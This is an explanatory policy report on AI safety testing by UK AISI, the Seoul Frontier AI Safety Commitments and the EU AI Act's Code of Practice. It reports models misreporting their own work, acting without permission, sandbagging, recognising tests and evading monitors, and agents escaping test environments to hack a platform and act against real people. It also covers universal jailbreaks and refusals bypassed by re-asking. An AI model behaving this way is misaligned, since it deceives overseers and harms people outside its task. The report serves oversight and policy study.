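In 2025 UK AISI also tested the first model to complete an expert-level hacking task, the kind that typically requires at least ten years of experience. The institute measured hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need to do them, and estimated that the length models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. Models still struggled with longer simulated attacks in which each step depended on the last.

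In biology, the best models had overtaken human experts on UK AISI's tests. On its private set of open-ended questions, people with PhDs scored 38%, while the best models scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher in relative terms. On questions about fixing failed experiments, the models' relative lead was almost 90%.

UK AISI also found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. Hong and colleagues found a weaker effect, but they tested laboratory work rather than written plans. UK AISI adds that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it reports no success rate or comparison group, so these studies cannot show how much models help with laboratory work.

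The rise in self-replication scores should be interpreted with similar caution. Models did best at early steps, such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. UK AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed in the real world.

The safeguard results were mixed compared with 2024. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested, but the effort required varied widely. For one model, an expert took ten minutes to find and use a publicly known attack that extracted answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. More capable models were hardly any better protected. Protection depended mainly on how much work the company had put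 into safeguards, and companies had focused most of that work on biological misuse.

Besides weapons and hacking, the institute studied how people use AI for emotional support and political information. In its survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. In an experiment on political questions, people who used a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet themselves.

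UK AISI admits it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot train them further or build special tools for each one. In one trial, two weeks of work on a model's tools and prompts raised its hacking score by nearly ten percentage points. The report also leaves out the names of models and companies, which the joint reports of 2024 had included. It describes one system that testers broke in ten minutes, but a hospital choosing a chatbot could not use that finding without knowing whose system it was.

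### Open and closed models in 2026

UK AISI did name models in July 2026, when it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, so network defenders with early access to the best closed models have until the open ones catch up to fix the weaknesses the closed models can exploit.

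UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months between leading open-weight models and the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched a model released five months before it.

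Testers also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines with no active defenders. The full attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, but UK AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. CAISI, the American institute's successor, reached a similar view of GLM-5.2's general abilities, comparing it to an OpenAI model from the previous December.

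The open models were also cheaper. One long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The DeepSeek model's safeguards offered little resistance, as it refused tasks only occasionally and the testers got past refusals by asking again.

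The narrowing may not last, because in April 2026 UK AISI had measured some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It did not predict whether open models would soon match them.

### What the tests changed

The clearest effect is that testers found weaknesses and told the developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), ministers said the institute was already helping companies "identify and fix" such flaws before their systems were widely used. Neither account establishes how serious the flaws were or how many the companies fixed.

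There is better evidence that testing strengthened safeguards. The best documented case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. The British and American institutes tested several versions on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before Anthropic deployed those models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the institutes' findings helped the company strengthen its protections. Anthropic benefits from appearing cooperative, but it also admitted that outsiders had found weaknesses in its defences.

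It is harder to judge how much of the wider improvement came from government testing. UK AISI attributes the progress since 2024 to extra layers of protection that several companies added, including these classifiers, and the companies had their own reasons to add them. Still, the institute's red-teamers were useful to developers because they were skilled attackers who would report a flaw instead of exploiting it.

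There is no publicly known case of a government test delaying or stopping a release. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet in October 2024 after both institutes had given it their initial findings, and their tests had shown that old jailbreaks still worked. A company might have postponed a launch after a bad result without disclosing it.

Tests also helped people outside the companies prepare. According to UK AISI, the jump in AI models' hacking ability in April 2026 prompted international warnings, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to strengthen their basic defences. This was close to the institute's original mission of minimising surprise, and it did not require any developer to hold back a model.

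### When a model notices the test

All these results are reliable only if a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere, which has become harder to assume. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a safety document called a system card. In passages quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported that Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

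A model that recognises a test may hide an ability or behave better than usual. Better behaviour would spoil a propensity evaluation even if the model had no plan to deceive anyone, because the testers would be measuring how it behaves when it recognises a test.

UK AISI looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. An automated monitor searched the models' written reasoning and found no case of a model stating an intention to underperform. In a few cases, though, models detected that they were being evaluated and behaved differently. The result was reassuring about the models of 2025, but the monitor could detect only sandbagging revealed in the written reasoning. Similar results will be weaker evidence if newer models can evade this kind of monitor.

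Testers at UK AISI trained small programs, called probes, to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) from a model's internal activity rather than its output. To get examples, they instructed models to underperform. In small models, the probes worked on both easy and hard tasks, while monitors that read the output became less accurate as tasks got harder. In a larger model that used external tools, both methods became less accurate. One reason may be that an honest mistake on a hard task looks much like a deliberate one. Sandbagging was also harder to detect in models trained to imitate weaker ones than in models told to do badly.

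Probes also require access to the model's internal activity, and developers normally let UK AISI use a model only through an interface that returns its answers. The institute has no legal powers, so it would have to persuade each company to grant that access.

Another response is to make tests harder for models to tell from real use, but realistic tests can be dangerous. UK AISI had given agents internet access in a hacking evaluation so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. In August 2026 it reported that, in a small number of runs, agents had used that access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the design of the tests.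 By 1 October it was ready to resume most of the paused tests. Some of those controls make a test safer by making it less realistic, which may also make it easier for a model to recognise as a test.

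## Risk thresholds: the Seoul commitments of May 2024

The Bletchley statement left open what a developer should do when a test goes badly. Six months later, on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies addressed this in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made on the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted together. Each company promised to set risk thresholds in advance, compare its test results with them, and hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below them. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they would work on shared thresholds.

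The companies came from more places than at Bletchley. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea, alongside Mistral, Cohere and the large American developers.

### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the eight commitments, numbered I to VIII, in full. Under the first, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work. It should also consider outside evaluations, including tests by its home government, but again only "as appropriate", so a company that sees no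 need for a government test can do without one.

A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Google's is the US government, although Google DeepMind is based in London. None of the sixteen companies had its headquarters in Britain, so UK AISI could count only as one of the "other bodies" that a company's own government might consider appropriate.

Under Commitment II, the main novelty, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and checks whether a model has crossed or is approaching them. It should consult "trusted actors", explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk or in some other way, provided that someone can assess whether a model has crossed it. Because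 each company chooses its own thresholds, two companies could get identical results from equally capable models, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the commitment.

Under commitment IV, a company whose model crosses a threshold continues only if it judges that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the threshold. Under commitment III, it explains how it will choose and apply those safeguards, such as changing the model's behaviour or guarding its weights more closely. If no safeguards can reduce the risk enough, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Bengio and colleagues use the term "if-then commitments" for such promises, in which a company takes a certain step if a model reaches a certain level.

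But each company estimates its own remaining risk, so the pledge constrains a company only if it is willing to conclude that its safeguards are not good enough.

Under Commitments V and VI, companies promise to keep improving their tests, thresholds and safeguards, and to give staff the responsibility and resources to carry out the other commitments.

Commitment VII requires companies to be public about how they carry out the earlier commitments, with two exceptions. A company may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. The first exception is easy to defend, since a full account of how a model helped someone make a virus would itself be dangerous. The second leaves the company to weigh its own secrets against the public's interest. In either case, the company should still share the withheld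 details with trusted bodies such as its home government, "as appropriate". Commitment VIII adds that companies will explain how, "if at all", governments, researchers and others take part in assessing their models.

Each company was to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why. They created no body to check compliance and set no penalty for failure. Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the commitments in the British press release, said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

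### Turning a threshold into a test

One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The wording appears in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the companies' frameworks. Most people would agree that a model with this ability needs strong safeguards, but they could easily disagree about whether a particular model has it.

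Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they need harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing cells and assembling a safe virus. The company must also choose the volunteers, decide what help the comparison group may use, and say how large a difference is "significant". Suppose it decides that a model reaches the threshold, and the company must act, if novices who use the model with its refusals switched off succeed at least twice as often as novices with only the internet.

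The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues in the summer of 2025 provides figures that can illustrate this. The figures can only serve as an illustration because the trial tested several leading chatbots together and set no threshold.

| What the company compares with the threshold | Increase | Against a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of novices who finished all three core tasks | 0.8-fold | below |
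| Best estimate for a typical task | 1.4-fold | below |
| Top of the plausible range for that estimate | 2.6-fold | possibly above |

A company that relied on the best estimate could release the model as it was, while one that promised to act unless it could rule out a doubling would have to add safeguards. If the rule allowed written plans in place of laboratory work and used odds instead of success rates, UK AISI's finding of a 4.7-fold increase would be well above the threshold.

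A larger trial would narrow the range, but it could not show that a doubling is intolerable while a 1.9-fold increase is acceptable. The right threshold depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how many they might kill and how much good the model does otherwise. Some of this is unknown, and how much danger the public should bear is a political judgement.

Whether a model reaches a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI measures the help its models give novices against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Amazon measures against publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search. If "existing tools" came to include rival chatbots, each new model might add little to the one before, and models could become very dangerous through small improvements without any company reaching its threshold. OpenAI's fixed date avoids this problem.

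xAI chose a number. It will deploy a model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal set about biology and chemistry. Anyone with the questions could check this, but the figure measures how often the model answers, which may be much less than it knows. It is also generous to a patient attacker. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. (Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse the same question every time.) xAI's limit for dishonesty is looser still: a model passes if it is dishonest less than half the time on a test that puts it under pressure to lie.

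Most companies prefer qualitative thresholds to numerical ones. Microsoft defends them as more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. This is reasonable, because a precise limit on a poor test can give false confidence. However, outsiders often cannot tell when a model has crossed a qualitative threshold.

### The thresholds that governments promised

A common threshold would have left fewer of these choices to the companies. The 27 countries and the EU made a start on one in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which describes two kinds of severe risk. In the first, a model could meaningfully help terrorist groups or other non-state actors acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. In the second, a model has the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people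 or copying itself without permission. The reference to tendencies went further than the Bletchley statement on testing.

Ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this more firmly, as an agreement to develop shared thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out together where risks became severe. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

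France's AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, produced no shared thresholds. Its final statement contained none and was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. The United States and Britain declined to sign it, which was a setback for the summits. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China did sign.

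Only the companies' own thresholds remained. The EU's code of practice later asked developers for measurable risk tiers, and California's law required large developers to describe their thresholds publicly, but both let companies choose the level.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

Paris was also the companies' deadline. A few days before the summit, four more joined the commitments: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai, as MLex (2025) reported. By December 2025, METR had found published frameworks from twelve of the twenty. It checked them for nine elements, including these:

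| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 | none |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full elicitation during tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

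Only six frameworks had all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The low count for elicitation is a particular weakness because a company can stay below its own threshold by testing badly.

Cohere and Nvidia, which had no capability thresholds, were the only companies to list unlawful discrimination as a risk in their frameworks. The commitments had asked for frameworks "focused on severe risks", and most companies took that to mean weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape control.

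Of the other eight signatories, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the remaining six (01.ai, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) as having published nothing similar. The six include all three Chinese signatories, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that the failure to publish was not specific to China.

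In Seoul, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found the twelve frameworks too vague for that. Readers could not easily predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its promises. A company that adopted the best practice of all its peers would score 54% on the study's scale, three times the median of about 18%, which suggests that most companies could improve a good deal just by copying their competitors. The scale reflects the assessors' view of good risk management, so a low score does not show that a company's models are dangerous.

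### Longer frameworks, weaker pledges

By the summer of 2026, several frameworks had become more detailed, but their central promise had weakened. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a red line. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. Anthropic retreated from its pledge in version 3.0 of its policy.

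The same companies had improved other parts of their frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covered manipulation, misalignment and the company's internal use of models. Meta described in more detail the threats it was guarding against, and Anthropic committed to third-party audits. The institute noted that legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were approaching. It also found that it was often unclear who could stop a model. OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and at Google DeepMind no internal body clearly had the power to halt a deployment against the executives' wishes. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and the institute told Mistral to publish a full one.

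A serious argument for a conditional pause is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead, and the public may be no safer. But every company can say this about its rivals, and if they all do, none will stop. Commitment IV makes no exception for competition. However, signatories may change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so a company that retreats from Commitment IV may not violate the wording of what it signed.

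### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model available, on 25 March 2025 and opened it to all free users within days. It published no safety report with the release, which it called "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said a report would follow when the model was ready for full launch. Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model, and Google did not answer.

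A short report with only a brief section on safety appeared after 22 days. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document, which described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers without naming them, according to TIME.

On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind. The letter came from PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. The list of signatories later grew to 63 and includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories wanted Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports, and name the governments and other outside parties that tested each model.

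Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. In a statement for *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), it said its models went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". It then told TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after the release. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as private testers.

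The case that Google broke the commitments is stronger on commitment VIII than on commitment I. Commitment I requires an assessment before deployment, and Google said it had run its own tests by then. It did not have to involve UK AISI. Even *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, accuses the company of violating only the spirit of this clause. Under commitment VIII, Google had promised to explain how governments took part in its assessments, but for five months it did not, even when reporters asked. Google could answer that the commitment sets no deadline. That may be correct, but an explanation is of limited use to people who have already been using the model for months.

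The commitments do not define deployment, but calling a model "experimental" is still a weak defence, because the label does not reduce the harm a model can do when it is open to hundreds of millions of people. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared releasing a model this way to a carmaker asking the public for feedback on what happens when the brakes fail.

Other companies had also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one on its Deep Research tool, and xAI had released Grok 4 in July without one. OpenAI issued none for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so a company can sometimes avoid them for one model by arguing that it has a better one.

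The British government never said publicly whether Google had complied. When an MP asked in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and welcomed a recent update to Google's framework (Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025)). In another question, in January 2026, the government was told that Google had given UK AISI access to its next major model, Gemini 3, before release, and was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. The minister Kanishka Narayan declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Britain had helped obtain a promise from companies to explain governments' role in their testing, but it now treated much of that information as confidential.

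### Two OpenAI models in 2026

Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not yet dangerous, so the dispute never tested the pledge to hold a model back. Two OpenAI models came closer to testing it in 2026.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Critical is the higher of the two main levels in OpenAI's safety framework, above High. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release. Earlier models had rated no higher than High, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its testing and paused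 internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

This is close to the procedure the companies had described in Seoul. OpenAI had fixed a threshold in advance, treated an uncertain result as a reason to act, and added safeguards before going further. It was also under pressure because its agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company had paused much of its model development for two weeks, as the journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported. Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI released Astra in early September, less than four weeks after the warning.

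The second model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI researchers had raised concerns about the model during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

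Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

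The decision shows that a company will sometimes act on a bad result to its own disadvantage, even when no law or government test forces it to. But it is weaker evidence for the Seoul pledge than it first appears. Jain described results on propensity evaluations, while the thresholds in OpenAI's framework, at least in the version METR reviewed in December 2025, are for capabilities in biology and chemistry, hacking and AI self-improvement. That version lists the ability and tendency to undermine safeguards, including by deception, as a research subject without a threshold. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes a separate process that could block a model on alignment grounds before staff used it. So the company may well have had a fixed standard for GPT-6.1, but Jain publicly explained the decision by comparing the model with its predecessor, and an outsider could not have predicted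 it from the published thresholds.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold this model back. Customers have little use for an agent that misreports its own work, and the company expected its next models to be more capable. A harder test of commitment IV would be a reliable, profitable model that available safeguards could not make safe enough. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra were sufficient, and the commitments left that judgement to the company.

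## A duty to evaluate: the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act of 2024 has required companies that offer the most capable AI models in the European Union to evaluate them. The European Commission enforces this duty through its AI Office. The Commission can question a company's judgement that its safeguards are sufficient and, in an extreme case, take the model off the European market.

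### The Act and the Code

Article 55(1) of the Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order, but the developer can contest this.

Developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing such as red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against intruders.

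A separate Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, covers what Article 55 does not specify: which dangers to test for, how much effort to put into testing, and what result should stop a release. Thirteen independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies, civil society and other specialists. The nine responsible for the chapter on safety and security included Yoshua Bengio, who also led the research synthesis that governments commissioned after Bletchley, and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired a round table at the summit. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments that a company can follow to meet Article 55.

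Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. A company that signs has a recognised way to show this, but Samwald and colleagues warn that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The AI Office could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

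In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code said they had assumed the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they meant. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, most of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria. Computing power is easy to measure before a model is tested, but a fixed threshold identifies the most advanced models only temporarily.

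### From a risk to a report

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model that is good at finding software flaws. Under the Code, the developer first identifies the systemic risks the model could pose (Measure 2.1). Large-scale cyberattack is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The developer then writes scenarios of how the harm might happen, such as a criminal gang using the model to break into hospital networks.

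Next, the developer evaluates the model (Measure 3.2). Where relevant to the risk, the tests must cover both the model's capabilities and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Part of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody expected. The developer can otherwise choose its methods, and the Code's examples include sets of questions, red-teaming and human uplift studies.

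These tests must be at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond the best practice accepted among developers. A company therefore cannot defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors' tests are equally weak.

The Code then requires the developer to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be (Measure 3.4). Most companies had avoided this step by basing their limits on model capabilities. The Code accepts a rough estimate. A developer may give a probability distribution or a range of damage in euros, or just rate an attack as "unlikely" and its impact as "high". A rating in words is easier to give honestly when the evidence is poor, but harder for a regulator to prove wrong.

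To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the developer compares the model with "systemic risk tiers" that it has defined in its safety framework (Measure 4.1). For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though the developer may add propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the developer decides in advance what would count as a more dangerous result. Developers still set the tiers themselves, as they did after Seoul, but they must now justify their choice to the AI Office.

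The comparison must include a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, improvements to the model after the test, and safeguards that attackers manage to remove. In the earlier example, a tester measured GPT-4 at 30% against a threshold of 35%. If that threshold were a tier, a developer could put the model below it only with good reason to believe that better elicitation and later improvements would add less than five points. The Code does not fix the size of the margin but requires it to be "appropriate" for the risk.

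The developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable (Measure 4.2). If it finds them unacceptable, or can foresee that they soon will be, it must first reduce them to an acceptable level. It can do this by adding safeguards, restricting who may use the model, delaying the release or recalling a model already on sale. It then repeats the assessment.

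This is close to the pledge that companies made in Seoul. The Code's version may cause difficulties for signatories whose newer safety frameworks make a pause depend on what their rivals do. They could argue that a risk is acceptable if a competitor's model already poses it. The Code calls for developers to study other models on the market, but it makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful.

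Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report (Commitment 7). The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It includes every test result relevant to the risks, a description of how the model's capabilities were elicited, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. With these samples, officials can check whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because the testers' software crashed. Developers normally have to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models.

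According to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, the drafters strengthened the reporting commitments instead of including key performance indicators, which would have been set measures of how well a company was doing.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. The report is due by the time of release, but a company acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim one without delay. The interim report must give the company's reasons for going ahead, but it can leave out the detailed results. Officials might therefore receive those results three weeks after release. Some participants at Bletchley had wanted "gates" before release, but the Code leaves the release decision to the developer. The regulator can later ask the developer to explain it.

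The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Mistral signed the Code but had published no safety framework under the Seoul commitments by December 2025. For any model covered by Article 55, it would have to give the AI Office an unredacted framework, but the public might see only a summary.

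### What makes a test good enough

Appendix 3 of the Code sets standards for the tests themselves, a subject that the Bletchley statement had not covered at all and the Seoul commitments had left to the companies. Every evaluation in the full assessment before release must meet three scientific conditions:

- **Internal validity:** the result is accurate for the setting in which testers obtained it. The sample is large enough, for instance, and the model did not see the answers in training.
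- **External validity:** the result is a reasonable guide to how the model would behave outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions.

For external validity, a developer might document how its simulated company network differs from a real one. It would have to record, for example, a lack of active defenders, like that in the network UK AISI used in 2026.

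The rules on elicitation are stricter than anything governments had agreed before. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out the model's capabilities as people who might misuse it would, using similar prompts, tools and further training. They must also test the model with the tools it will have in normal use. If the developer plans to sell it as an agent that can run commands, testers must give it that ability rather than test it only in a plain chat window.

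Testers also have to guard against sandbagging. The Code's definition of deception includes a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". The Code requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this danger, but researchers do not yet have reliable ones, so a developer could comply and still miss a hidden ability. The safety margin is supposed to cover that uncertainty, but it is hard to decide how large it should be for an ability that testers cannot see.

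Evaluation teams need enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, so a developer might justify a shorter period for a simple automated test, but it would have much more trouble justifying three days for a new study of biological weapons. Teams also need enough computing power, staff and engineering support to find the software bugs and refusals that can make a model look weaker than it is.

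Teams must also have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards, often called a "helpful-only" model because nobody has trained it to refuse. This is more access than Matt Clifford, Sunak's summit representative, thought necessary in 2023. Testers can use a helpful-only version to find out what a thief could do with stolen weights, and access to internal activity would let them use probes like UK AISI's to detect sandbagging.

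### When a company can do without outside evaluators

The Code requires a developer to run its own tests and, for each systemic risk, to bring in qualified evaluators who do not depend on it financially and are free to reach their own conclusions. The developer must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

The Code goes further than the Act by making external evaluation the normal practice, with two exemptions. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation but does not specify that an outsider must do it. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its binding articles, mentions "internal or independent external testing" as alternatives.

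The first exemption applies when a company cannot find a suitable outside evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. If it still fails to appoint one, it can continue without one, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption is practical because few people can competently test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. It also means a shortage of evaluators leads to less outside testing rather than a delay.

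The second exemption is for a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares the new model with a reference model that has already gone through the full assessment, or that was on the market before the Code appeared. It needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it will usually choose one of its own. The exemption applies to one risk at a time and has three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
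- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

The figures in this example are invented. Outside evaluators tested model A's hacking ability before its developer released it. The developer now wants to release three more models.

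| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Outside test of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the reference | 40% | 52% | 30% | already done |
| B, a smaller and cheaper version | 37% | 50% | 30% | not required |
| C, an upgrade | 39% | 60% | 29% | required |
| D, which can work unattended for days | 40% | 52% | 30% | required |

The exemption makes most sense for Model B, because a second month of outside testing would probably find little that the first missed. Model C is worse than A on two benchmarks but still needs an outside test because it is clearly better on the third. Model D has the same scores as A but fails the last condition, because an agent that can continue an attack for days may be more dangerous than its benchmark scores suggest.

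The weak point is that a developer may disregard "minor increases" in capability if they do not materially increase the risk. Suppose model E scores two points higher than A on every benchmark, and the developer treats this as minor. The developer still does its own assessment of E, and the AI Office still receives a report on it. E can then be the reference for model F, which scores another two points higher. After ten such steps, the latest model would be 20 points above A, and the developer would not have needed an outside evaluator to test any of the ten for hacking.

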